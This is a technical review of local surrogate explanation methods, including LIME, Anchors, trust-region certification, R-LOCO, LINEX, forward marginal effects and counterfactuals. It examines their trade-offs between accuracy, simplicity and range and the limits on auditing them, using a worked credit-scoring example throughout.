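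Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, argue that the aim of an explanation should be defined before a method is proposed, and that the field has done the reverse. The methods they review include the boundary method of Laugel, who is a co-author. They plot the neighbourhoods that six methods generate for the same instance and the same neural network, and these look very different. All six methods are meant to explain the prediction, but none starts from a stated need, so a practitioner whose methods disagree cannot tell which is right.

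Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a customer whom a bank has refused credit. The customer may want to know how they differ from similar people whom the bank accepted, while a regulator may want to know whether the same model discriminates. These needs call for different information from the model, and Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that one method can serve both.

Stating the aim would rule out some neighbourhoods. To answer the customer's question, for instance, the neighbourhood should be near the decision boundary rather than a wide average over all applicants. But the aim would not always determine the neighbourhood's size. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that Local Surrogate does not settle how large the ball around the boundary should be, and that the boundary may run close to the customer in several directions, which a single ball would miss.

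## The trade-off between accuracy, simplicity and range

Even an analyst who knows what an explanation is for must trade off accuracy, simplicity and range, as Wachter and colleagues describe. For a smooth model with one feature, a short calculation shows how much of one quality the analyst must give up to get more of another.

### How far one line can reach

Suppose the second derivative of the black box $f$, which measures how fast its slope changes, is never larger than $M$ in size. Then on any interval of length $w$ there is a straight line that stays within

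$$\frac{Mw^2}{16}$$

of $f$ everywhere. One such line meets the curve at two points, $a$ and $b$, each at a distance of $0.354w$ from the middle of the interval. The error of a line through two points of a curve is $\tfrac12 f''(\xi)(x-a)(x-b)$ for some $\xi$ in the interval, and with these two points the product $(x-a)(x-b)$ never exceeds $w^2/8$ in size. Nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about $f$, because a parabola with second derivative $M$ reaches it exactly. The tangent at the middle, which is what the gradient gives, has a guarantee only half as good, $Mw^2/8$.

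If the analyst covers a range of length $L$ with $n$ separate lines of equal length, each one spans $L/n$, so the error is at most

$$\frac{ML^2}{16n^2}.$$

Doubling the range with the same number of lines multiplies this bound by four. Keeping the bound the same over the doubled range takes twice as many lines.

For the curve $x - 2\sin x$, the second derivative is $2\sin x$, so $M = 2$. If the analyst tolerates an error of 0.1, each line can cover a length of about 0.89, and 12 lines are enough for a range of 10. The bound is cautious where the curve is nearly straight. Around $x = 0$, a single line stays within 0.1 over a length of about 2.2. Around $x = 1.57$, where the curve bends most, that length is only 0.90. Two applicants can therefore receive equally accurate lines that cover very different lengths.

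With several features, the number of linear pieces needed depends mostly on how the features interact. Cutting each of ten features into 12 intervals makes $12^{10}$ cells, about 62 billion, and a model with complicated interactions could need a separate linear piece in each. If the model just adds up a separate curve for each feature, 120 short lines can describe all ten curves to within 0.1 each.

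The bound doesn't apply to models whose outputs jump, because they have no finite $M$. For example, the bank adds 10 points once income reaches £35,000. Any line over an interval with that threshold inside it is wrong by at least 5 points somewhere, however short the interval. But two flat pieces, one on each side of the threshold, describe the rule exactly over any range.

### Why a wider region can appear to fit better

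The largest error of the best line cannot fall as the region grows, because a line that stays within 0.1 of the curve over a long interval also stays within 0.1 over every shorter interval inside it. The average error can fall, and the table shows both errors for $x - 2\sin x$, with equal weight on every input between $-h$ and $h$.

| $h$ | Smallest possible largest error | Average squared error of the least-squares line | $R^2$ |
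|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.99 |

The largest error stops growing at 2 because the line $y = x$ is never more than 2 away from the curve. The average squared error falls a little between $h = 5$ and $h = 10$. $R^2$ is 0.99 for both the narrowest and the widest region, although the largest error is about 25 times as large in the widest.

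The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* measures error as the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's output and the black box's predicted probability. For a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) trained on data about liver patients, the error of a linear surrogate called LEMON fell from 0.295 at a width of 0.3 to 0.003 at a width of 4. This is probably because the classifier gives almost the same probability to most of the very distant variants, so a nearly flat line fits them, even though they are nothing like the patient being explained.

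### Starting from the whole model

Wachter and colleagues wrote about the trade-off in 2017, and two other papers from that year address it with surrogates for an entire model rather than a neighbourhood. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, optimise fidelity and interpretability together. Their method, BETA, produces a few compact decision sets (groups of if-then rules), each of which explains the black box in a well-defined region. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, replace the complex model with a much more interpretable one. They argue that this model reflects the statistical properties of the original as long as the approximation is good.

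If a surrogate has to describe the whole of a complicated black box, the analyst must accept either more rules or more error. LIME keeps the surrogate to one short linear formula but gives up range, because the formula describes the model only near the input being explained. Wachter and colleagues treat range as a third quantity alongside accuracy and simplicity, which makes the two approaches comparable.

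*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) tested how much complexity a reader can cope with. Graduate students in machine learning used extracted decision trees to compute counterfactuals and to identify risky subpopulations. The trees were at least as interpretable as the alternatives. But these students already knew how to read a decision tree, so the result is weak evidence about loan applicants.

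### Buying range with complexity

If a linear surrogate is accurate only over a limited range, one option is to use a nonlinear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* does this with HF-LIME, which fits a MARS model made of joined straight segments. Unlike LIME, HF-LIME also draws its variants from a ball around the instance.

LEMON samples from the same kind of ball as HF-LIME but fits a straight line, which helps separate the effect of the sampling from that of the bends. Across five datasets, three types of black box and six widths, LEMON's error averaged 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% below LEMON's. Much of HF-LIME's 64.8% advantage over LIME therefore probably comes from the sampling rather than the bends. The test also suits the two newer methods, because its 50,000 fresh variants come from the distribution they both sample from.

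Allowing bends in the explanation sometimes keeps it accurate over a wider neighbourhood. On a random forest trained on wine data, LEMON's straight line had an error of 0.051 at a width of 0.3, and HF-LIME, which allows bends, had the same error at a width of 1, more than three times as wide. On a neural network trained on credit data, HF-LIME's error was only 4–11% below LEMON's at widths of 0.3 and above. On a neural network trained on breast cancer data, the straight line was more accurate at LIME's default width, with an error of 0.228 compared with 0.287.

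On eight datasets, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared three surrogates: a linear model, an ordinary decision tree, and their soft tree, whose splits are gradual. The black box was always a neural network with four hidden layers. They measured stability as the similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means the features keep the same relative importance.

| Dataset | $R^2$, line | $R^2$, ordinary tree | $R^2$, soft tree | Stability, line | Stability, soft tree |
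|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The soft tree had the highest $R^2$ on every dataset except Ames Housing, where the line had the highest by a wide margin. On California Housing, the ordinary tree achieved most of the soft tree's improvement over the line. These comparisons measure accuracy at one range, so they don't show how much wider a range the soft tree could cover at the line's level of accuracy.

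Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the lower stability can be useful, because more variation between runs raises the chance of finding an especially faithful explanation. That could help a developer who runs the method many times. But an applicant gets only one explanation, and on data like Digits, a second run could have given her a noticeably different one.

Both papers assert that their surrogates remain readable, and neither tests this on readers. There are reasons to doubt it. HF-LIME can combine the coefficients of all the segments that involve a feature into one number for that feature. Suppose a bank's score rises by 0.6 points per £1,000 of income up to £35,000 and by 0.2 after that. MARS can write this as

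$$\text{score} = c - 0.6\,(35 - x)_+ + 0.2\,(x - 35)_+,$$

where $x$ is income in thousands of pounds and the subscript means that a negative bracket counts as zero. If combining the coefficients means adding them, income gets −0.4, although more income helps at every level. The low error belongs to the full formula, and an applicant who sees only the combined number doesn't get the benefit of it.

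The soft tree has a similar problem, because a rule read from one path may describe only part of what the surrogate computes. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that one can read off such a rule by tracing the path from root to leaf. An ordinary split sends an applicant fully to one side, while theirs uses the function $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold, and they set $\gamma = 1$. For an applicant 0.2 above the threshold, this gives 0.20, where an ordinary split would give 1. Unless training sharpens the splits, many leaves therefore contribute to her score.

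### No line suits every neighbourhood

A more fundamental limit applies to any family of surrogates that cannot reproduce the black box exactly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* states it as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $G$ be the family of simple models, let $\ell$ be the measure of error, and define the distance between the black box and the family as

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x),$$

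the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best model in the family. The theorem says that however accurate an explanation is on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$.

The explanation is a member of $G$, so its largest error over all inputs is at least that of the best member. It must therefore be wrong by at least $d(f, G)$ at some input, and the claim holds for any neighbourhood that includes that input.

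For the curve $x - 2\sin x$ and straight lines, $d(f, G)$ is 2 if we measure absolute error. A line that matches the curve to within 0.1 around zero must therefore be wrong by 2 or more somewhere else. Its error grows without limit farther from zero, because the line slopes down while the curve climbs overall.

The proof picks the second neighbourhood to be as bad as possible, so it may lie far from the applicant or consist of applications that nobody would ever submit. The theorem does not establish at what distance the explanation starts to fail, or for how many people it fails. If the black box is itself linear, $d(f, G)$ is zero and the theorem has no force. The theorem does imply that there is no best explanation until someone specifies the neighbourhood. The best explanation is then the one that minimises the error there.

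The paper uses the linear case to check whether an explanation method can recover a black box that already belongs to the simple family. It also recommends fitting the surrogate on one set of variants and testing it on another, which LIME implementations don't appear to do. This matters more for nonlinear surrogates, because they can more easily fit chance patterns in one sample.

### How many people an explanation covers

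An interval length such as 0.89 tells an applicant little about whether an explanation covers many people or almost none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, measure range by counting people instead. They treat a local explanation of a yes/no decision as a pair: a region $R_x$ around the instance $x$, and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the black box within it. Two quantities describe the pair:

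$$\text{local loss} = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr], \qquad \text{local mass} = \Pr\bigl[x' \in R_x\bigr],$$

where $x'$ is a random real case. The local loss is the share of people in the region about whom the explanation is wrong, and the local mass is the share of all people who fall in the region. If the region contains only the applicant, the local loss is zero but the explanation says nothing beyond her own decision. If it contains everyone, the bank might as well use the simple classifier and discard the model.

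Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which no region in between works either. Their data lie on three concentric spheres, very close together, in $d$ dimensions, one for each feature. Each sphere holds a third of the cases. The black box labels cases on the middle sphere "no" and cases on the other two "yes". An explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier, which labels cases on one side of a flat boundary "yes" and cases on the other side "no".

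They prove that for any case on the outer sphere, every such explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or has a local mass of at most

$$3^{1-d}.$$

With three features, this allows a region to contain up to a ninth of all cases, which is hardly a restriction. With ten features, the maximum falls to one case in 19,683, and with 20 it is less than one in a billion.

This happens because the spheres are curved. A very small ball around a case on the outer sphere contains only a patch of that sphere, so answering "yes" for every case in it is correct. A larger ball also contains patches of the other spheres, and no flat boundary can separate them well because they curve around one another. In $d$ dimensions, cutting the angle of a small patch to a third divides its share of the sphere by about $3^{d-1}$, so small patches hold very few cases when $d$ is large.

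The example depends heavily on the choice of a linear surrogate. The black box's decision depends only on the distance from the centre, so the rule "no if the distance is between these two values" is short and covers everyone without error. The theorem doesn't exclude a simple explanation from another family, but it shows that an analyst who insists on a line can lose almost all of the range, even when the model isn't complicated.

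### Checking an explanation from outside

Local mass also determines how hard it is for outsiders to check explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees only a sample of real cases, each with its decision and explanation. Rejected applicants who pooled their letters from the bank would be in this position. The auditor estimates what share of the explanations have a local loss above some threshold $\gamma$.

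To test one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people from the same region. If each region holds 1% of applicants, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. If each holds one applicant in a billion, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the auditor can't tell whether the bank made the explanation up.

The lower bound on the sample size depends on $\lambda$, the smallest local mass of any explanation. If the sample is smaller than roughly $1/\lambda$, then for every auditing procedure and almost any distribution of continuous data, there is some black box and some explanation method on which the auditor gets the answer wrong at least a third of the time. The proof constructs situations that contain different shares of bad explanations but look identical to anyone who sees only a few cases in each region. Box-shaped regions with a constant answer in each are enough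 for this construction.

With a local mass of one in a billion and both of the auditor's error tolerances at 0.01, the explicit formula in the proof rules out samples of up to about 74,000, not a billion as the rough version of the bound suggests. A large bank has more applicants than that. The theorem is also about the worst case, so a particular bank's model may be easier to audit.

A matching upper bound shows that an auditor can succeed with about

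$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, apart from constants and logarithms. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is how much the auditor may blur the threshold, as a proportion of $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the estimated share. If every region holds at least 1% of applicants and $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are both 0.1, the second term is a million. That is a guarantee for every possible model, and a real audit might need far fewer, but it suggests that checking explanations from decisions alone is demanding even when the regions are fairly large.

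Most of the difficulty comes from the auditor's lack of access to the model. An auditor who could query the bank's model and knew how realistic cases are distributed within a stated region could generate cases there instead of waiting for them to turn up. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 queries would then be enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever its local mass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need more access to the model. They add that a low local loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model and still mislead in other ways.

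### What the recipient can conclude

An applicant cannot audit the bank's model, because she has only one decision and one explanation. What she can conclude from them depends on what she already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper on gradients discussed earlier, counts an explanation as informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be, so ruling out a few functions is not enough by itself.

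Suppose the applicant on £30,000, who scores 52, learns that her score is rising by 0.6 points per £1,000 at that income, and that the slope is never steeper than 1 point per £1,000 in either direction. Her score on £40,000 could be anywhere from 42 to 62. Knowing the gradient of 0.6 does not narrow this range, because the slope may change immediately after £30,000. Günther and colleagues note that a bound on the slope is not enough without a limit on how fast the slope changes.

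Such a limit can come from the explanation itself. Suppose the bank guarantees that, between £20,000 and £40,000, the slope changes by at most 0.02 for each £1,000 of income. Then the score at £40,000 is

$$52 + 0.6 \times 10 \pm \tfrac12 \times 0.02 \times 10^2 = 58 \pm 1.$$

She now knows that a salary of £40,000 would not get her the loan. The line in the first section suggested that £43,300 would be enough, but that salary is outside the guaranteed region, and she knows only that her score would be between 53.7 and 62.3.

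If the slopes are bounded, such a guarantee is enough to make the gradient informative. Stating a region helps only if it comes with a similar guarantee about how the model behaves there. "We fitted this line to incomes between £20,000 and £40,000" provides no guarantee, because the line could fit badly over the whole interval.

Using information from a wider range doesn't by itself make an explanation informative. SHAP, another popular method, assigns each feature a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. It uses the model's outputs across much of the data, but it is still uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can have regions small enough to fit any sample of other cases without changing the applicant's SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has a limited depth.

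Gradients, by contrast, are uninformative even for trees only three levels deep, because a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Whether a model counts as simple therefore depends on the kind of explanation. Knowing that a bank uses shallow trees may not help much if it adds up hundreds of them, because the sum can behave like a very deep tree.

Under this definition, an explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the remaining functions at all, so even a guarantee about a region with one case in a billion would qualify. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how much information an explanation carries, or how much a person would need. Their negative results are more robust, because presenting an explanation differently can't add information to it. But these results assume that the recipient knows almost nothing about the model. If a bank disclosed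 that its score never falls as income rises, that would change what an applicant could conclude from the same explanation.

### How far the limits apply to ordinary tabular models

The evidence from real data is mixed. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's experiments, a plain line accounted for most of the variation in a large neural network's output over the neighbourhood on Ames Housing ($R^2$ of 0.87) and Diabetes (0.89). On California Housing it reached only 0.30. A high $R^2$ can occur alongside large errors near the instance, as the table for $x - 2\sin x$ showed, but the low score on California Housing does show that the line missed most of the model's behaviour there.

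Small local mass, on the other hand, does not need an unusual construction. Suppose the features are independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, and take a ball of radius 1 around the average applicant. A calculation from the chi-squared distribution gives its local mass:

| Features | Share of people within the ball |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 10 | 1 in 5,800 |
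| 20 | 1 in 5.8 billion |

If the 20 features of the German credit data behaved like this, a ball of that size around an average case would almost certainly contain none of the other 999.

Correlation between features makes the problem much milder. If ten features consisted of five copies each of two underlying quantities, the same ball would contain 9.5% of people instead of 0.017%. Real features are rarely exact copies, but income, rent, savings and credit limit all partly reflect how well off someone is. The number of features a bank records is therefore a poor guide to how many people an explanation covers. An analyst can instead count the past applicants who fall inside the region.

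The shape of the region also matters. A ball restricts every feature. A region that only requires income and debt to fall in the same quartiles as the applicant's contains about one person in 16 if the two are independent, however many other features the model has. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect Anchors, a method that produces rules of this form, to remain auditable on tabular data with few features. But the other features can take any value within such a region. If the effect of income depends on one of them, an explanation that mentions only income and debt will be wrong for some of the people it covers.

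## Explanations that say how far they hold

A linear surrogate's coefficients do not show which other inputs they apply to. Several methods include this range in the explanation by attaching a coverage figure, a certified distance, a group of similar cases or a specific change to the input. The analyst still has to make a choice in each method, and in some of them that choice can reverse the explanation, just as LIME's kernel width can.

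### Rules with a precision and a coverage

The creators of LIME later replaced its linear formula with an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe an anchor as a locally "sufficient" condition for a prediction. It names a few features, and as long as those stay within the stated limits, the decision almost never changes, whatever the other features do. Two numbers describe a rule $A$ for an instance $x$:

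$$\text{precision} = \Pr[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A], \qquad \text{coverage} = \Pr[z \text{ satisfies } A],$$

where $z$ is a random variant. The analyst sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and the software looks for the rule with the most coverage that reaches it.

1. It cuts numerical features into bins, so that "income at most £32,000" can serve as a condition.
2. It starts from an empty rule and tries adding each condition that is true of the applicant.
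3. For each candidate rule, it draws variants that satisfy the rule and counts how many receive the applicant's decision.
4. It extends the most precise candidates until some reach the minimum precision with the required confidence.
5. It returns the one with the highest coverage.

Suppose the line from the first section, $40 + 0.6 \times \text{income} - 0.75 \times \text{debt}$, were the bank's entire model. Nobody on £32,000 or less could score above 59.2, so the rule "income at most £32,000: refused" has a precision of 100%. If £32,000 is the median income, its coverage is 50%. The applicant on £30,000 learns from the rule that paying off her debt would not get her the loan, but not what would. The £32,000 threshold comes from the bins, and the model's real cut-off for someone without debt is £33,300.

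The method has more trouble with applicants close to the decision boundary. Someone on £36,000 who owes £3,000 would score 59.4 and just miss the loan. If her bins run from £32,000 to £44,000 for income and from £2,000 to £6,000 for debt, the narrowest possible rule requires both to fall within those ranges. The bank would refuse only 53% of the people this rule covers, assuming they are spread evenly, so no rule reaches 95% precision. The Alan Turing Institute lists this failure among the method's limitations, along with its arbitrary thresholds and the amount of sampling it needs. If every sampled variant gets the same decision as the applicant, 59 variants are enough to show with 95% confidence that a rule's precision is at least 95%, but a rule with a true precision of 96% needs about 1,000.

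Precision also depends on how the software draws the variants. If everyone in that box owed close to £6,000, the bank would refuse 74% of them instead of 53%. A precision figure therefore applies to real applicants only if the variants resemble them.

Anchors is a method for explaining classifiers, and Alibi's software guide, *Anchors*, covers its use on images and text as well as tables. The method gives no rate of change, so an applicant cannot use it to find out how many points an extra £1,000 would add.

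### A certified distance

An analyst can also measure how far an existing explanation holds, without changing its form. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) start from an explanation, a measure of its fidelity and a minimum fidelity $\theta$. They look for the largest cube, centred on the instance, where the explanation's fidelity is at least $\theta$ at every point. The cube's half-width, $w$, measures how far the explanation holds.

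The Ecertify algorithm tests one cube at a time. If it finds no violation, it tries a larger cube, often twice the size, and queries only the part outside the cube that has already passed. If it finds a violation, it tries a cube whose size is halfway between the one that failed and the last one that passed. After a set number of rounds, it returns the largest cube that passed.

The simplest version of Ecertify tests a cube by using all $Q$ of its allowed queries on random points. A more complex version samples around several centres, drops the half with the highest fidelity, and uses the remaining queries around the others.

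The running example is $f(x) = x - 2\sin x$, with the instance at zero. The fitted line has a slope of −0.76 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and a slope of 1 at $\sigma = 5$. The half-widths below are calculated directly from the curve, with absolute error as the measure of fidelity.

| Largest error allowed | Half-width, falling line | Half-width, rising line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.11 | Unlimited |

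Both lines now come with an accurate range. But Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest using the size of the trust region to compare explanation methods, and here that comparison depends on the error allowed. An analyst would prefer the falling line if the allowed error were 0.1 and the rising line if it were 2.

The certificate is also probabilistic. If the explanation fails in a share $p$ of the cube, the chance that $Q$ uniformly random queries all miss the failure is

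$$(1-p)^Q \le e^{-Qp}.$$

With 1,000 queries, the test almost never misses a failure that fills 1% of the cube, but it misses one that fills 0.1% about 37% of the time. Failures can be that small when there are many features. If the explanation fails only where all ten features are above the applicant's values, the failure fills 1/1,024 of the cube. The general bound that Dhurandhar and colleagues prove has the same form. The share it depends on is determined by the black box, which is unknown, although they say the bounds can be estimated in practice. Their adaptive search should find small failures more often if fidelity declines gradually towards them.

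The cube's shape also limits the region, because a cube extends equally far in every feature. The bank in the earlier example adds 10 points at an income of £35,000. If the analyst tolerates an error of 2 points, the cube around £30,000 has to stop before that jump, because no line can stay within 2 points of the score on both sides of it. If £15,000 is one standard deviation of income, the cube's half-width is limited to a third of a standard deviation. The same limit applies to debt, even if the line describes the effect of debt perfectly over its full range. With ten independent features, a cube of that size around an average applicant would hold about one person in 680,000.

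### Groups of cases with similar explanations

Amoukou and Brunel, whose German credit test appeared earlier, look for a middle ground between explaining one case and explaining the whole model. They divide the cases into regions and give every case in a region the same explanation.

Amoukou and Brunel are motivated partly by a negative result about local Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP computes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the applicant's features one at a time. They prove that this value can give importance to a feature that the model does not use anywhere near the instance, even if the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their theorem covers models that apply a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions.

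Suppose a bank scores applicants without a guarantor by adding their income and debt, and applicants with one by adding their savings and job tenure. Each feature is scaled so that its average is zero and a higher value raises the score. Half of all applicants have a guarantor. One applicant has an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.8. She has no guarantor, so her savings don't affect her score.

If the calculation reveals her savings after the missing guarantor, the expected score does not change. If it reveals them before, the expected score rises by 0.4, because there is still a 50% chance that savings count. Averaging the two orders, which are equally common, gives savings a Shapley value of 0.20. Income gets 0.15 by the same method. Savings, which the bank ignored in her case, therefore rank above income, which it used.

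A defender of SHAP could reply that Shapley values compare the applicant with the whole population, in which savings do matter. This is reasonable, but it means that the range of a "local" Shapley value is the entire dataset. The theorem's wording also partly obscures a limit, which is that a feature the model ignores in every region still receives a value of zero when features are independent.

The alternative that Amoukou and Brunel propose, R-LOCO, works on a fixed table of inputs and outputs, without further queries to the black box.

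1. The analyst trains one model on all the features and further models that each leave one feature out.
2. For every case, the analyst records how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. A clustering algorithm groups cases for which these losses are similar, even if the inputs themselves are not.
4. The explanation of a case is the average loss for each feature within its group.

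With features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss for applicants without a guarantor would be 1/3 for income, 1/3 for debt, 1/3 for the guarantor, and zero for savings and tenure. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely inside one of the model's linear regions, its explanation does not depend on the formulas used in other regions. The proof does not cover features that define the boundaries, such as the guarantor. If the group includes cases from other regions, the resulting error is proportional to their share.

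They tested the method on three artificial models and counted how many of the locally important features each method ranked at the top.

| Artificial model | R-LOCO | R-LOCO with the true regions | LIME | Local Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 97% | 100% | 53% | 41% |
| With curved terms | 86% | 100% | 43% | 30% |
| With interactions | 67% | 94% | 44% | 44% |

These models consist of separate regions, so they suit a method that looks for regions. LIME also ran with its default settings, which cover nearly the whole range of the data, so its poor score is not surprising. The gap between the first two columns is more informative because it shows how much imperfect grouping alone worsens the results. On real data nobody knows the true regions, so an analyst cannot check the theorem's condition directly. Amoukou and Brunel suggest checking how much the losses vary within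 each group instead.

The printed rule can also put a new case in the wrong group, because it picks the group with the smallest total distance to the case, which favours groups with few members. Averaging the distances would avoid this.

R-LOCO's losses have no sign, so an applicant cannot learn from them whether to raise or lower a feature. They can also hide a reversal in the direction of a feature's effect. If the output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, the squared losses are identical in both halves, so the method cannot separate the people whom $x_2$ helps from those whom it hurts. Amoukou and Brunel point out this failure and suggest adding signed differences to the clustering.

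### Removing features whose effect changes sign

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) deals with reversals by reporting an effect only if several neighbourhoods agree on its direction. Its method, LINEX, splits each coefficient into parts, one for each neighbourhood, and reports their sum. It adjusts the parts in turn, choosing each to minimise the error of the summed line in its own neighbourhood while keeping the part's size within a limit $\gamma$.

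Suppose separate fits in two neighbourhoods would give slopes of −0.76 and +1.00. The adjustments push one part down to $-\gamma$ and the other up to $+\gamma$, and the sum is zero. If the separate slopes are 0.73 and 0.98, one part rises to $+\gamma$ while the other settles at $0.73 - \gamma$, and the sum is 0.73. In general, for two neighbourhoods with independent features and a large enough $\gamma$, the theorem states that

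$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the two slopes have opposite signs} \\ \text{the slope closer to zero} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A demonstration in the supplement uses neighbourhoods of two sizes, with variances of 0.5 and 2. For one feature, the coefficients from the separate neighbourhoods were −0.033 and 0.084. Pooling the samples gave 0.029, which hides the disagreement. LINEX gave zero. For a second feature, with coefficients of 0.098 and 0.102, LINEX gave 0.093.

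The main experiments resampled both neighbourhoods from the same set of variants, so the two differed only by chance, not in range. This protects against sampling noise but, like repeated runs at a single width, cannot show whether an explanation depends on range. To protect against the choice of range as well, users have to choose and supply neighbourhoods of different sizes.

On the Iris flower data, LINEX's signs were more consistent than LIME's, scoring 0.80 against 0.65, with nearly the same fidelity. The paper's consistency score runs from 0, when positive and negative signs are equally common among an instance's neighbours, to 1, when they all agree. On clothing images, with realistic variants, LINEX had lower fidelity, with an average error of 0.100 compared with 0.001 for MeLIME, a LIME variant.

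*Locally Invariant Explanations* argues that it makes little sense to advise one person to raise their salary and a very similar person to lower theirs. That is a sound objection to bad advice, but if the bank's model does treat the two people in opposite ways, a coefficient of zero hides this. The supplement reports a related weakness near class boundaries. On six images, blanking out the pixels that MeLIME ranked highest always changed the classifier's decision, while blanking out those LINEX ranked highest never did. The paper calls such cases rare.

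### The effect of a named step

An analyst can avoid fitting a surrogate altogether by changing the input and reporting what happens. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call the result a forward marginal effect:

$$\text{FME} = f(x + h) - f(x).$$

The step $h$ can change one feature or several at once, such as £15,000 more income and £4,000 less debt. The effect is exact for that step, unlike an estimate made by multiplying a gradient by the step. In the running example, the gradient at zero is −1, so the estimate for a step of 3 is −3, but the actual change is +2.72.

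Two exact numbers say nothing about what happens between them, so Scholbeck and colleagues add a non-linearity measure. It compares the black box along the path from $x$ to $x + h$ with the straight line that joins the two ends:

$$\text{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(x + th) - f(x) - t \cdot \text{FME}\bigr)^2\, dt}{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(x + th) - \bar{f}\,\bigr)^2\, dt},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average output along the path. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, which introduces software for the method, explain how to read it. A value of 1 means that the straight line describes the path perfectly. At 0, the line does no better than the average output, and below 0 it does worse. The measure has no lower limit, because the line has to pass through both ends and may miss everything in between.

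| Step from $x = 0$ | Change in output | Non-linearity measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.68 | 0.83 |
| 1.90 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 3 | +2.72 | −0.89 |
| 10 | +11.09 | 0.75 |

The sign of the effect still reverses with the step size, but the results no longer conflict because each is reported with its step. At a step of 1.90 the effect is zero, but the non-linearity measure is strongly negative, which shows that the feature is not irrelevant. At a step of 3 the measure is also negative, so readers can't assume that a third of the step would give a third of the gain. A step of 1 would lower the output.

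Forward marginal effects also work on models whose outputs jump. In the example with the 10-point jump at £35,000, a step of £4,000 from £30,000 gives an effect of zero, as the gradient does. A step of £6,000 crosses the jump and gives an effect of 10 points, with a non-linearity measure of −0.40.

A large step can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on inputs between −5 and 5 and found that steps of 1 from points above 4 gave irregular effects that should not be interpreted. They suggest reducing the step in such cases, but the result then describes the effect of a smaller change. When several features change together, the non-linearity measure covers only the path on which they all change in proportion, so it does not cover the path of someone who pays off debt first and gets a raise later.

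The user still has to choose the step, which Löwe and colleagues list as a limitation. They recommend thinking about the choice beforehand and suggest using a natural unit, such as one kilogram of body weight, or one standard deviation if no unit is obvious from the context.

### A point instead of a slope

Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues prefer to local linear models, work in the opposite direction from forward marginal effects. The user specifies the desired output and learns of an input that produces it, rather than specifying a change in the input and learning the new output. The software runs the black box on the counterfactual input, so there is no approximation error.

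The direction of the advice can still reverse when the target changes. In the running example, the smallest change that raises the output by 0.5 is to lower $x$ by 0.56. To raise the output by 1, the person has to increase $x$ by 2.38. Each answer is correct, but only for a change of exactly that size. Someone who followed the first but lowered $x$ too far, to $x = -2$, would end up with a lower output than at the start.

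With more than one feature, the user also has to define what counts as near. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) notes that a counterfactual is usually defined as the "closest" input with a different outcome, and that methods define closeness differently. The table shows what happens to the applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £8,000 if the bank uses the linear formula from the first section.

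| Measure of distance | Income needed | Debt allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, in pounds | £35,200 | £1,500 |
| Sum of the changes, in pounds | £33,300 | £0 |
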